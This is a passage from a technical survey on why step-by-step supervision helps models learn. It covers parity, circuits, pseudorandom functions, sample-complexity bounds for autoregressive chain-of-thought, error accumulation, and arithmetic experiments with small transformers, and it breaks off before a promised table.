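Plain chain-of-thought training used the same labels as teacher forcing but still failed on the two larger subsets. With 32 hidden bits, its average error over the steps fell considerably at first, and then training became unstable. Its error on the answer never fell below that of a model that always outputs 0. The answer depends on all 30 other partial results, and a model that gets most of them right predicts it no better than a model that has learned nothing. The labels help only if the model can build on correct steps during training, or can wait until its own steps are correct.

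In the run with the check, the loss dropped sharply each time the model solved a level, and the filter then let the next level start. Unlike in the theorem, Kim and Suzuki left out the rounding and used smaller learning rates over many updates. They also replaced the random strings with a test of whether any attention weight exceeded 0.4, and added a small extra gradient from the error on the answer. The experiment therefore supports learning level by level more than the exact procedure in the proof.

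### Running products and the number of examples

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) decomposes parity without a tree, by adding one hidden bit at a time. With bits written as 0 and 1, the first step copies the first hidden bit, the second adds the next hidden bit modulo 2, and so on until the last step gives the answer. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the hidden positions 1, 2 and 4, the intermediate results are 0 and 1, and the answer is 0. Each step depends on the token just before it and on one other position, so the model has to find a single position at each step.

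They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn this version from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient descent needs only a constant number of steps, which the proof divides into three phases. Given the current token, only one earlier position correlates with the next token, and the feedforward part of the network picks up this correlation first. The attention then shifts to that position, and finally the network learns how to combine the two tokens. After training, the attention at each step lies almost entirely on the correct hidden bit.

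Wen and colleagues also prove that, without the steps, a learner making a constant number of passes over the data needs a number of examples exponential in k, the size of the subset. The proof assumes that the learner has less than about d·k bits of memory, and it doesn't require an adversary or large batches. With so little memory, the learner can't hold enough examples to work out the subset. The limit also rules out Gaussian elimination, which stores about d equations of d bits each.

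The memory limit matters when applying the result to real networks, because d·k is 120 in the largest case on 30 bits, while the transformers in the experiments have millions of weights. The positive theorem covers only subsets with between d/log⁵ d and d/log⁴ d bits, up to a term for the failure probability. At 100 input bits, that range contains no whole number, so evidence about practical sizes has to come from the experiments.

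In those experiments, Wen and colleagues trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and counted the examples they needed to reach 100% accuracy. With 30 input bits and subsets of one to four bits, the number of examples grew exponentially with subset size when the models were trained only on answers, and far more slowly when they were given the intermediate steps. With 100 input bits, a one-layer model given the steps learned parity on subsets of 20 to 100 bits, and the number of examples grew roughly linearly with subset size. When trained only on answers, the model used all ten million examples allowed for subsets of four bits or more.

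These runs used fresh examples throughout, but repeating the same examples narrows the gap on small subsets. With 20 input bits and a subset of six, most of the models learned the task from answers alone when given up to 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples. With steps, five passes were enough. With a subset of 12, every model trained only on answers stayed near chance, even with up to eight layers and up to a million examples. With steps, a model learned this subset from six passes over 10,000 examples, or from about 60,000 fresh examples.

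More data sometimes made learning from answers harder. On the subset of six, a four-layer model succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million, which is close to the 1,048,576 possible inputs. This fits the direction of Kim and Suzuki's hardness theorem, which gets stronger as the training set grows, but Wen and colleagues didn't test that connection. They point to the attention weights, which gradually concentrated on a few positions in the successful run while the loss was still flat, but stayed spread out in the failed run.

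Wen and colleagues also looked for concentrated attention outside parity, using two versions of the language model Qwen2-7B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Attention was more concentrated when the text included a worked solution than when it gave only the question and the answer, and more concentrated still in the version trained further on mathematics. They take this as a sign that the steps in real solutions also depend on only a few earlier tokens. The evidence is indirect, because they measured attention in trained models, not how many examples the models needed to learn. Their score also uses the most concentrated token in each text, so a text with a worked solution could score as more concentrated just because it has more tokens.

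## From parity to every efficiently computable function

Parity becomes learnable with step supervision because it splits into two-bit products, each of which is easy to learn. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time also splits into tiny steps. Wies and colleagues use this to prove that step supervision makes every such function learnable, even though some of them cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone.

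### Every gate as a training target

A Boolean circuit computes a function by passing bits through a fixed network of gates. Each gate applies a simple operation, such as AND or OR, to a few earlier values. Any program that runs in polynomial time has a circuit of polynomial size for each input length. One way to see this is to write out the memory of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, after every step. The memory is a tape of cells, and the content of a cell after a step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step. A machine that runs for 1,000 steps visits at most about 1,000 cells, so the full record has around a million entries, and a few gates can compute each entry from earlier ones.

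Wies and colleagues order the gates so that each one comes after its inputs, then append all the gate outputs to the input as labels. Their guarantee for recurrent networks requires each label to be a low-degree polynomial of a weighted sum of a few earlier tokens. For a gate with inputs a and b, the sum n = a + 2b has a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each combination of inputs, so a polynomial in n of degree at most 3 can give the output of any such gate. For AND, the polynomial −1 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/3 equals −1 (false) at 0, 1 and 2, and +1 (true) at 3. The same method works for any gate with a fixed number of inputs, so the number of examples and updates stays polynomial in the size of the circuit. As with parity, the exponents are too large to be practical.

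A learner can also test candidates one by one, as it can for parity, but it now has to find each gate's operation as well as its inputs. A gate that comes after 1,000 tokens has 499,500 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible operations on two bits, or about 8 million candidates. Several may fit all the examples, perhaps because two tokens always match in the data. This doesn't matter as long as the test inputs come from the same distribution. If the learner sees only the final answers, it has to get all the gates right together, so the numbers of candidates for each gate multiply.

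### Functions built to be unpredictable

The negative half of Wies and colleagues' result requires functions that are easy to compute but impossible to predict from examples. Cryptographers build these as pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, and anyone with the key can compute the output quickly. No polynomial-time program that sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish the outputs from coin flips by more than a negligible margin.

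An efficient learner that predicted one output bit correctly 51% of the time on new inputs would break this guarantee. One could train it on outputs of unknown origin and check its predictions, and if it did better than chance, the outputs could not be coin flips. So if the pseudorandom function is secure, no such learner exists. This holds for every efficient algorithm, including algebraic methods like Gaussian elimination, which can learn noise-free parity.

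The examples contain enough information to learn the function, but finding a key that fits them is difficult. A 128-bit key gives 2¹²⁸ candidate functions, and by the bound for finite lists of candidates, about 19,000 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali described a way to construct these functions in 1986, and it shows what the intermediate steps give away. It starts from a public procedure G that turns a secret string s into two new strings, G₀(s) and G₁(s), which look random to anyone who doesn't know s. The input bits then decide which of the two strings to keep at each stage. For the input 011:

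- s₁ = G₀(key)
- s₂ = G₁(s₁)
- s₃ = G₁(s₂), and the answer is the first bit of s₃

In end-to-end training, the learner gets the input 011 and a single output bit. With step supervision it also gets s₁, which is the same for every input that begins with 0. The steps after s₁ use no secret information, so a learner that knows G can now compute the function on all of these inputs, which are half of the total. One more example, beginning with 1, lets it compute the function on the other half, though neither example contains the key. A learner that doesn't know G also has to learn its gates, and the circuit argument applies to those too.

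Wies and colleagues conclude that for some classification problem, a simple network trained with intermediate steps reaches any desired error rate in polynomially many updates, while without the steps, the error of every polynomial-time learner stays within any chosen constant of one half. The second result can rest either on a cryptographic assumption or on the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can certify that random logical formulas have no solution. Nobody has proved either assumption. A proof of either would also show that P differs from NP, because if the two were equal, an efficient program could find a small circuit that fits the examples.

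### A separate linear predictor for each step

Learners even simpler than the recurrent network in this proof are enough. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) uses a linear predictor, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A linear predictor can't compute the parity of two bits in one step, but it can if it first outputs an intermediate token z, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. The answer is then 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2z ≥ 1.

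The same idea works for larger subsets. Let s be the number of 1s among 32 hidden bits. Six tokens give s in binary. The first records whether s ≥ 32, the second whether what is left after subtracting any 32 is at least 16, and the rest continue with 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the sixth is the parity of s. The tree of two-bit products needs 31 labels for the same task, while here the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the subset size. The steps are also easy to learn. On random inputs, each hidden bit agrees with the second label about 57% of the time and every other bit agrees 50% of the time, so each hidden bit can be identified separately.

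Malach gives each step its own predictor. As in the teacher-forcing bound, the total error is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so a chain of learnable steps is learnable. Every efficiently computable function has a polynomial-size circuit of threshold gates, and each gate is one linear predictor. Linear predictors can therefore learn any such function when the training data include the gate outputs.

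Malach points out that the difficulty remains, because someone has to supply long sequences of intermediate tokens. He calls the number of tokens needed the length complexity, and shows that one can sometimes trade it against computing time. For example, if the hidden subset has 32 of 64 bits, making each label the product of a larger block of earlier tokens reduces the number of intermediate tokens but increases the computing time.

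| Tokens multiplied per label | Labels, including the answer | Candidate blocks for the first label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 11 | 635,376 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.4 billion |
| 32 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Wies and colleagues left open whether a constant number of intermediate labels could be enough. It isn't enough if the labels are products, because the blocks then grow with the input and the search becomes exponential. But if a label can be a number, parity needs only one intermediate label, the count s. Linear regression can learn s because it is the sum of the hidden bits, and a lookup in a table of 33 entries then gives its parity.

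### One predictor reused at every step

A language model uses the same weights for every token, but Malach's learner needs a new predictor for each step, so it has more to learn when the computation is longer. Joshi and colleagues consider this the main deficiency of his framework and study a single predictor applied repeatedly. One of their examples is a linear threshold that reads the last d bits of the string and appends one new bit each time.

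Take d = 2, the input 10 and the chain 1, 1, 0. Let w₁ be the weight on the last bit, w₂ the weight on the one before it, and b a constant. The chain gives three conditions:

- the string ends in 10 and the next bit is 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0
- the string ends in 01 and the next bit is 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0
- the string ends in 11 and the next bit is 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

The weights −1 and −1 with b = 1 satisfy all three. In general, each observed bit adds one linear inequality, and linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time.

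If the learner sees only the final 0, the two bits before it could be any of four combinations, and each combination gives different inequalities. With 100 examples there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to fill in the missing bits. Joshi and colleagues prove that no other method runs in polynomial time either, under the standard assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn threshold circuits of a certain fixed depth even slightly better than chance. This assumption follows from several better-known conjectures, for example that inverting RSA encryption is hard.

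Their proof turns any such circuit into one reused threshold, so an efficient learner for reused thresholds could also learn the circuits. But a circuit with 10 inputs and 10 gates in two layers may need a threshold that reads more than 3,000 bits, while separate predictors need ten steps that each read at most 20 bits. The number of bits the threshold reads stays polynomial for a fixed depth, which is enough for the hardness proof, but its growth makes reused thresholds a poor model of general computation. Reused thresholds also can't store more than d bits.

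Joshi and colleagues therefore build a second class of predictors that can run any Turing machine with a given number of states. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To produce the next token, the predictor adds up the past moves to find the machine's position on the tape, finds the last symbol written there, and looks up the next step for that state and symbol in a table. Predictors for different machines differ only in this table.

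When the training data includes the steps, learning amounts to copying the machine's transition table, and each token shows one entry. A machine with 20 states and three symbols has 60 entries however long it runs, so the number of examples needed depends on the machine's size, not its running time.

Learning is this easy because Joshi and colleagues built the tape-reading procedure into the learner. They show that attention, the operation transformers use to look up earlier tokens, can carry out this procedure, but they don't prove that gradient descent on a transformer would find the weights for it.

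### AND and OR in one attention head

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for a much simpler task, computing the AND or the OR of a hidden subset that contains a fixed fraction of the d input bits. The learner is a single attention head with no other layers, and it has to identify the subset. If the training data include the ANDs of pairs of hidden bits, one gradient step puts about half of the attention for each pair on each of its two bits. The number of examples needed is of order dᵉ, for any small e > 0. Hu and colleagues prove that without the pairs, no algorithm can find the subset, even from exponentially many examples.

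But conjunctions (ANDs of some of the inputs) are a textbook example of a function that is easy to learn from answers. Juba and Everett's lecture notes, *CSE 513T Theory of Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (2015), present the elimination algorithm, which starts with a conjunction of all the inputs and their negations. For every example with answer 1, it deletes the terms that are false in that example, since a true conjunction can't contain them. With n inputs, (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of inputs. (The theorem as printed omits the factor of 2 that its proof requires.) For 64 inputs and 1% for both ε and δ, that is about 121,000 examples. Lecture notes from UT Austin's *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005) give the corresponding algorithm for ORs, which deletes the terms that are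 true in examples with answer 0.

The two results don't conflict, because one is about predicting the answer and the other is about finding the hidden subset. Hu and colleagues draw the inputs uniformly at random, so the AND of 32 hidden bits equals 1 only about once in 4.3 billion examples. The elimination algorithm ends up answering 0 every time, which is almost never wrong. Finding the subset is hard because each answer gives almost no information about it. When the input has 32 ones among its 64 bits and the answer is 0, the example rules out only one of the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets.

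An example with answer 1 is far more useful, since it rules out about half of the irrelevant bits. Ten such examples would usually identify the subset, but collecting them takes about 43 billion examples when the inputs are random.

The hardness therefore comes from the data. Hu and colleagues describe the task without steps as computationally intractable but learnable with enough data, but their proof works by limiting the number of examples so that every answer is 0. For 32 hidden bits, that limit is about three examples, ignoring constants. Once the data contain enough examples with answer 1, elimination finds the subset in a single pass. Any exponential running time would then come from reading the data, not from a difficult search. For parity, by contrast, about 70 examples usually determine a subset of 32 out of 64 bits, but finding it is hard.

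Pair labels help here mainly by adding information. Each label equals 1 in a quarter of the examples, so elimination can identify all the pairs from under a hundred examples. The theorem concerns only whether the attention weights pick out the hidden bits, not whether the head computes their AND. The head's weighted average of two differing bits is ½, while their AND is 0.

### Worst cases and natural tasks

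These hardness results may not apply to a natural task such as translation or fault diagnosis. A pseudorandom function is hard to predict because a cryptographer designed it to be. The other results show that no efficient learner succeeds on every function in a large class, and a natural task may well be one of the easy functions in that class.

This objection is largely right. Joshi and colleagues, comparing their approach with ordinary neural networks, point out that similar theory shows no efficient algorithm can train neural networks in general. Yet people train useful networks every day. A proof that a class is intractable is weak evidence that any particular task in it is hard to learn.

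The positive results apply more readily to natural tasks, because a guarantee for every efficiently computable function includes the natural ones. If someone can supply the intermediate steps, supervising them is enough to make such a task learnable. But the theorems don't show that natural tasks need this supervision.

Wies and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which tasks need decomposition. They cite a partial answer from 2022 by Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz, who studied networks with one hidden layer in an idealized limit. In that setting, a network can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ from a number of examples proportional to the input length. The first term lets the network detect x₁, which then lets it detect x₂, and then x₃. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no single-variable term to start from.

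A natural task is more likely to be learnable from answers alone if some partial progress improves the predictions. Most standard methods stayed near chance on the shape images of Gülçehre and Bengio, which suggests that a task can lack this property even if it involves no cryptography.

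## How many examples step supervision saves

A learner with unlimited computing time can check every candidate rule against its data. Cryptographic functions and large parities are then no longer hard to learn, and hiding the intermediate steps does harm only if the examples without them contain too little information. Whether they do depends on the class of rules the learner chooses from.

### One rule applied T times

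Joshi and colleagues assume that a single unknown next-token rule from a known class generates all T tokens of every chain. Malach instead learns a separate predictor for each step, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T, even when every step is visible. A single reused rule could in principle be learned from the same number of examples whether it runs for ten steps or ten thousand.

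For a finite class of rules, the bound on the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps T, whether the learner sees only answers or full chains. Each rule gives exactly one answer per input, so N rules produce at most N different input-to-answer functions, however long they run, and the bound grows with log N. Parity is a finite class, so the gap between learning it with and without step supervision comes from the difficulty of the search, not from a shortage of data.

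### Classes with infinitely many rules

A class whose rules have real-valued weights is usually infinite, so log N is useless. Learning theory instead uses the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label with every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For example, the rules "output 1 if the number is at least c", one for each c, have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can never give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Learning a class of VC dimension V takes on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

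This count applies to a rule that runs once. If the rule runs T times and the learner sees only answers, Joshi and colleagues show that about V·T examples are enough. For every V and T, they also construct a class that needs about this many. Any learner given fewer than V·T/2 examples will, for some rule in that class, have at least 25% error with probability at least 80%.

A toy class of rules shows how this can happen. Each rule has a secret list of 1,000 bits, and the input is a number i from 1 to 1,000. The rule writes out its list one bit at a time, then gives bit i as its answer. If the text so far contradicts its list, the rule writes 0.

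The VC dimension is 1. If a rule outputs 1 after some partial list, its secret list must begin with that partial list, and this determines its output after every other partial list of the same length or shorter. Yet each answer reveals only one bit of the secret list. With random inputs, a learner needs about 690 examples to see half of the bits, and guessing the rest leaves it with 25% error. If the examples include the steps, one example reveals the whole list.

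In general, the steps help by showing which inputs the rule was applied to. A class of VC dimension V can label n inputs in at most (en/V)ⱽ ways, and the learner needs fewer examples to tell the rules apart when there are fewer possible labellings. A chain of T tokens contains T prefixes, each labelled with the token that follows it, so m chains act as mT examples of the one-step rule. With answers alone, the learner doesn't know which prefixes occurred. Each input could have led to any of about 2ᵀ strings, so n rises from mT to m·2ᵀ. For V = 10, m = 1,000 and T = 100, the base-2 logarithm of the bound is about 147 with the steps and 1,081 without them.

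Because only the logarithm matters, the required number of examples grows with V·log T when the steps are visible and with V·T when they aren't. Joshi and colleagues also consider the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing inputs one at a time. It is at least as large as the VC dimension and can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1, as with rules of the form "at least c".

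| Next-token rules | Answers only | Every step visible |
|---|---|---|
| N rules | log N | log N |
| VC dimension V | V·T | V·log T |
| Littlestone dimension L | L·log T | L·log T |

These are the best general guarantees from Joshi and colleagues' paper, omitting the dependence on ε and δ. For each entry, some class needs that many examples, except that they couldn't tell whether the log T factors were necessary.

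### The log T factor

Learning with visible steps doesn't require the log T factor. Hanneke and colleagues removed it for every class of finite VC dimension, but their bound instead contains the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2^(V+1). For V = 10 that is 2,048, far larger than the log T it replaces. They also show that for some natural classes, including linear predictors, the ordinary one-step count of (V + log(1/δ))/ε examples is enough.

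*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) proves this for every class, with a suitable generalization of the VC dimension when there are more than two tokens. The bound can't be improved in general, because learning chains of length one is ordinary learning. But for every new input, Li's learner has to build a new graph of all the chains that the class could produce on the training inputs and that input.

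*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a simpler learner that achieves the same number of examples for two-token alphabets. It draws random samples with replacement from the training chains, finds a rule that fits each sample, and chooses every token by a vote among these rules. For larger alphabets, the number of examples is optimal up to a factor of the logarithm of the alphabet size. The chain length T affects only the number of voters, which is about log₂(2T/δ). For δ = 0.01, that is 18 voters for a thousand steps and 28 for a million.

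Voting helps because different rules fail at different steps. Suppose 18 rules each err independently at 1% of the steps. A single rule completes a thousand-step chain without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. The vote can fail only at a step where at least nine rules are wrong, and the chance of that anywhere in the chain is less than one in a billion. Real rules trained on overlapping data share some of their errors, so the actual gain is smaller.

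The log T factor can remain when a learner returns a single rule that fits all the training chains. Li proves that, for some class and some way of choosing among the rules that fit, the average error is at least of order V·log T/n after n chains. This may be the more relevant case, since developers usually train one language model, not a committee. The increase is still modest, because going from 100 steps to 10,000 only doubles log T. Altabaa and colleagues also show how to compress the committee into a single rule using extra unlabeled inputs.

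These guarantees assume that the training chains contain no errors and that some rule in the class writes them exactly.

### Growth rates for answers alone

When training examples omit the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed can grow with the number of steps, T, at almost any rate up to linear. Hanneke and colleagues show that for essentially every standard growth rate r(T) between constant and linear, there is a class whose end-to-end VC dimension lies between r(T) and 2r(T). At 10,000 steps, this dimension might be below 200 for a class where r(T) is √T, and above 10,000 for another class with equally simple one-step rules.

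Hanneke and colleagues prove that no single number can predict this rate for every class of one-step rules, the way the VC dimension predicts how many examples ordinary learning needs. No number assigned to each class can both identify the classes for which the examples needed grow more slowly than T and bound that slower growth. Knowing that every step is simple therefore isn't enough to predict how many answers the learner will need.

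The results also depend on a finite VC dimension. When it is infinite, for some classes, predicting the answer requires no learning if T is even, but no learner succeeds if T is odd, even with step supervision.

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count the mistakes a learner makes when an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. After each prediction, the learner sees either the correct answer or the correct chain. If it sees the chains, it makes at most L mistakes, however long the chains are. To achieve this, the learner writes a whole chain with its best one-step predictor and then compares it with the correct one. Every token before the first wrong one is right, so the first wrong token is an ordinary one-step mistake, and the adversary can force at most L of those.

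With answers alone, the learner can't locate the first wrong token, and the bound becomes L·log(L·T), up to a constant. Every standard growth rate from constant to logarithmic occurs for some class. Some classes also need on the order of L·log T random examples, so the log T factor in the "answers only" column of the Littlestone row is necessary.

Seeing the intermediate steps doesn't always reduce the number of mistakes a learner makes. For the reused linear thresholds on d bits in Joshi and colleagues' hardness proof, the best possible mistake count is of order d² with or without the steps when the chain has at least two tokens.

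### Random next tokens

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so even a full chain shows only one random draw at each step. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a learner that must estimate the probability that the last token is 1. They measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra penalty for predicting with the wrong probabilities.

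Chain length can matter even when the learner sees every step. Suppose a rule writes 1 with probability 0.001 at each step, and keeps writing 1 once it has done so. After 1,000 steps, the last token has about a 63% chance of being 1. A learner that rounds 0.001 down to 0 makes a tiny error at each step, but it predicts that the last token will never be 1.

Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that learning from chains to error ε takes no more examples than learning the one-step rule to error ε/T. This bound can't be improved much, because some finite classes need a number of chains proportional to T/ε.

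Learning from answers alone takes at most about T/ε times as many examples as learning from full chains, if the chain learner must meet a somewhat stricter error target. Again, some classes come close to this limit. If both learners have the same target, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, but the classes that make it so large are artificial, and their design depends on the required accuracy.

They also study a more natural class, in which the probability of writing 1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the last d bits. For chains of d² steps, learning takes on the order of d/ε examples if they show the full chain and d²/ε if they show only the answer, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100, showing the steps reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 100. Joshi and colleagues had found a similar gap between their bounds for linear thresholds, d·log T with full chains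 and d² with answers only, but didn't know whether it was real.

### How much a step reveals about the answer

The counts so far describe whole classes, and they can hide large differences between kinds of steps. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much the steps help to rule out wrong candidates. The information that one example provides against a candidate rule h is the negative logarithm of the probability that h and the correct rule agree on both the steps and the answer for a random input. The CoT information at error level ε is the smallest such value among candidates whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

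For a finite class of N candidates, (log N + log(1/δ))/I examples with steps are enough to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where I is the CoT information. The CoT information is never smaller than ε, so if the steps come from a rule in the class, adding them can't hurt a learner with unlimited computing time. One example with steps replaces roughly I/ε answer-only examples.

In a simple test case, a lock has a secret 10-bit code, and the answer is 1 only if the 10 input bits match it. A learner that always answers 0 is wrong on just one input in 1,024, so it needs the code only to get a lower error rate. With answers alone, a wrong code gives a different result from the right one on only two of the 1,024 inputs. The information per example is then −log(1022/1024), or about 0.002, and the bound gives about 5,900 examples for 99% confidence.

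If each example also includes one step per position that records whether that bit matches the code, a wrong code disagrees with the correct steps on every input. The information is then infinite, and a single example reveals the code.

A different choice of steps for the same lock gives no such gain. Suppose each step records whether all the bits so far match, as a program checking the code might. A wrong code that differs only in the last bit then produces the same steps as the right one unless the first nine bits match, which happens on two inputs in 1,024. The information for this candidate is therefore 0.002 again. The steps eliminate some other codes sooner, but the guarantee has to cover the code that is hardest to eliminate.

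The same calculation for parity gives log 2, with or without the partial results. If the hidden subset is {2, 3, 5, 8}, the candidate {2, 3, 5, 7} has the same first partial result, and its second is wrong exactly when its answer is wrong, which happens on half of the inputs. So although the partial results make parity learnable by gradient descent, they don't change its CoT information.

Altabaa and colleagues also computed the measure for small simulated classes. One task was to decide whether a finite automaton accepts a string, with the sequence of states it passes through as the steps. For strings of length 10, the theory predicts that the steps reduce the number of examples about 600-fold, and the simulations showed a reduction between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of the information was in the early part of the state sequence. For reused linear thresholds on eight bits with chains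 of 16 steps, the theory predicts a 6-fold reduction, and the simulations showed about a 5-fold one.

In these simulations, the learner picked at random from all the candidates that fit the data, which is possible only for small classes. The close agreement is therefore better evidence for the formula than for how neural networks will behave.

The guarantee that steps never hurt fails when no rule in the class can produce the steps in the training data. Suppose some rule still gets every answer right by a different method. Every rule, including that one, gets every training chain wrong, so choosing the rule with the fewest wrong chains is no better than choosing at random. A learner that ignored the steps would have found the good rule. Training a model on solutions written by people could cause a milder version of this problem if the model calculates differently.

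### Errors along the model's own chain

At test time the model builds on its own steps, which can reduce the accuracy gained from step supervision. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the final error by the sum of two parts. The first is the error on the last question when all earlier steps are correct. The second is how much the model's answer changes because its own earlier steps led it to a different last question.

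In one of their examples, a model computes 7 × 26 by calling itself to get 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and then 140 + 42 = 182. If it gets 15 for 7 × 2 but makes no other mistakes, its answer is 192. It can add 140 and 42 correctly, so the first part of the error is zero. The second part is 10, although the original mistake was only 1.

How far such errors spread depends on the task. For example, suppose each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.001 and multiplies the error it inherits by a constant factor. With a factor of ½ the total stays below 0.002, with a factor of 1 it reaches 0.02, and with a factor of 2 it exceeds 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that the accumulated error likewise stays bounded, grows linearly or grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their proof assumes that small changes have limited effects on the model, on the way each question follows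 from earlier answers, and on the measure of error. If any one of these conditions fails, the accumulated error can be arbitrarily large even if the model is nearly right on every question.

In return, the model only needs to be accurate on the elementary questions. Training on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can be enough to compute 7 × 26, even if no training example multiplies a single-digit number by a two-digit number other than 10.

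### Rewards for whole chains

A similar question arises in reinforcement learning, where a reward can be given for each step or only for the whole chain. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the two for a fixed set of n recorded chains of H steps, where the reward for a chain is the sum of its step rewards. A learner given only the sums can fit a model of the step rewards by least squares, fill in the missing values and then use any method designed for step rewards. This adds an error of at most order H^(3/2)·√(C·log(K/δ)/n), where K is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the allowed failure probability and C is the largest ratio between how often the policy under evaluation takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded chains do. For fixed C, the number of chains needed therefore grows at most with H³, not exponentially.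 This is compatible with the exponential gaps for parity because the bound is on the number of chains, not computing time. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, log K is only about 42, but the least-squares fit has to search 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, and the theorem gives no efficient way to do it. C can also be exponential. For a language model, the situation includes all the text so far. If the recorded chains are random guesses, only about one in two billion has the correct 31 partial results, so C is about two billion.

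## Arithmetic and function composition in small transformers

Arithmetic is closer than parity to the tasks people give language models, and the methods taught in school already break it into steps. Researchers have used it since 2021 to compare training with and without intermediate steps.

### Early results with scratchpads

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned pretrained transformers with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Some models learned to give only the sum. Others first wrote out the school method in a block of text called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads solved the task, while those without failed at every size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were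 not in the training data, the models without scratchpads failed completely, and those with scratchpads improved with size.

Scratchpads need enough training data, though. Nye and colleagues also trained a 137-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs, using only 374 programming problems. It was right 10% of the time when trained on outputs alone and 5% when trained to write out the variables after every line.

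In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which covered most of the possible problems up to a certain size, such as three digits by three or four by two. When trained on answers alone, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on held-out problems of the same sizes. It failed on larger problems, even when the training data included scratchpads. Much longer training, costing $50,000 without scratchpads and $40,000 with them, didn't help.

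### Four-digit multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads from random weights on 80,800 of the 81 million multiplication problems with two four-digit numbers. Trained on answers alone, it got about 1% of the products right, even after 60 epochs (passes over the data). A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

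The failure was mostly in the middle digits. Computing an answer digit requires adding all the products of digit pairs that belong to its place, plus the carry from the previous place. Bai and colleagues define a quantity for this running sum, and its last digit is the answer digit. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the running sums from right to left are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The first sum needs one product, while the fourth needs four products and a carry that depends on six more.

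The model learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, then the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. The highest digit is easier than its position suggests because it depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers, a shortcut Dziri and colleagues had already found in GPT-3. The middle digits kept producing gradients, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training got stuck at a solution that doesn't connect these digits to all the inputs they depend on.

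Larger models trained on more data do better. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 answers and reached 29% on four-digit multiplication. They also list a result of 95% for MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model for arithmetic. The task is therefore learnable from answers to a considerable extent, but it takes a much larger model and more data.

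### Labels for values the model never writes

Bai and colleagues then gave their two-layer model the running sums as additional targets. They attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and penalized the squared difference between its output and the correct running sum. The model reached 99% accuracy. It still wrote only the answer, and it did not use the readouts to produce it.

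Bai and colleagues point out that this model had no supervision from a chain of thought. It did have step supervision, since the training data supplied eight correct intermediate results for each problem. Written steps usually provide both a training signal and a place to store partial results. This model had only the signal, which was enough for four-digit multiplication. Two layers can compute the product in a single pass, but gradient descent didn't find the right weights when the model was trained only on answers.

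The repair works only because the researchers knew which quantity to supervise. They concede that it is specific to multiplication.

### Removing the steps during training

Another approach, called implicit chain of thought, gives the model written steps at first and then removes them, so that it doesn't write them at test time. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the first version, which trains a second network to predict the hidden states of a model that writes its steps, and uses these predictions in place of the text.

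Deng and colleagues found a simpler method. They train a model to write all the steps, then delete a few tokens from the start of the steps in each epoch and continue training until only the answer remains. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Small.

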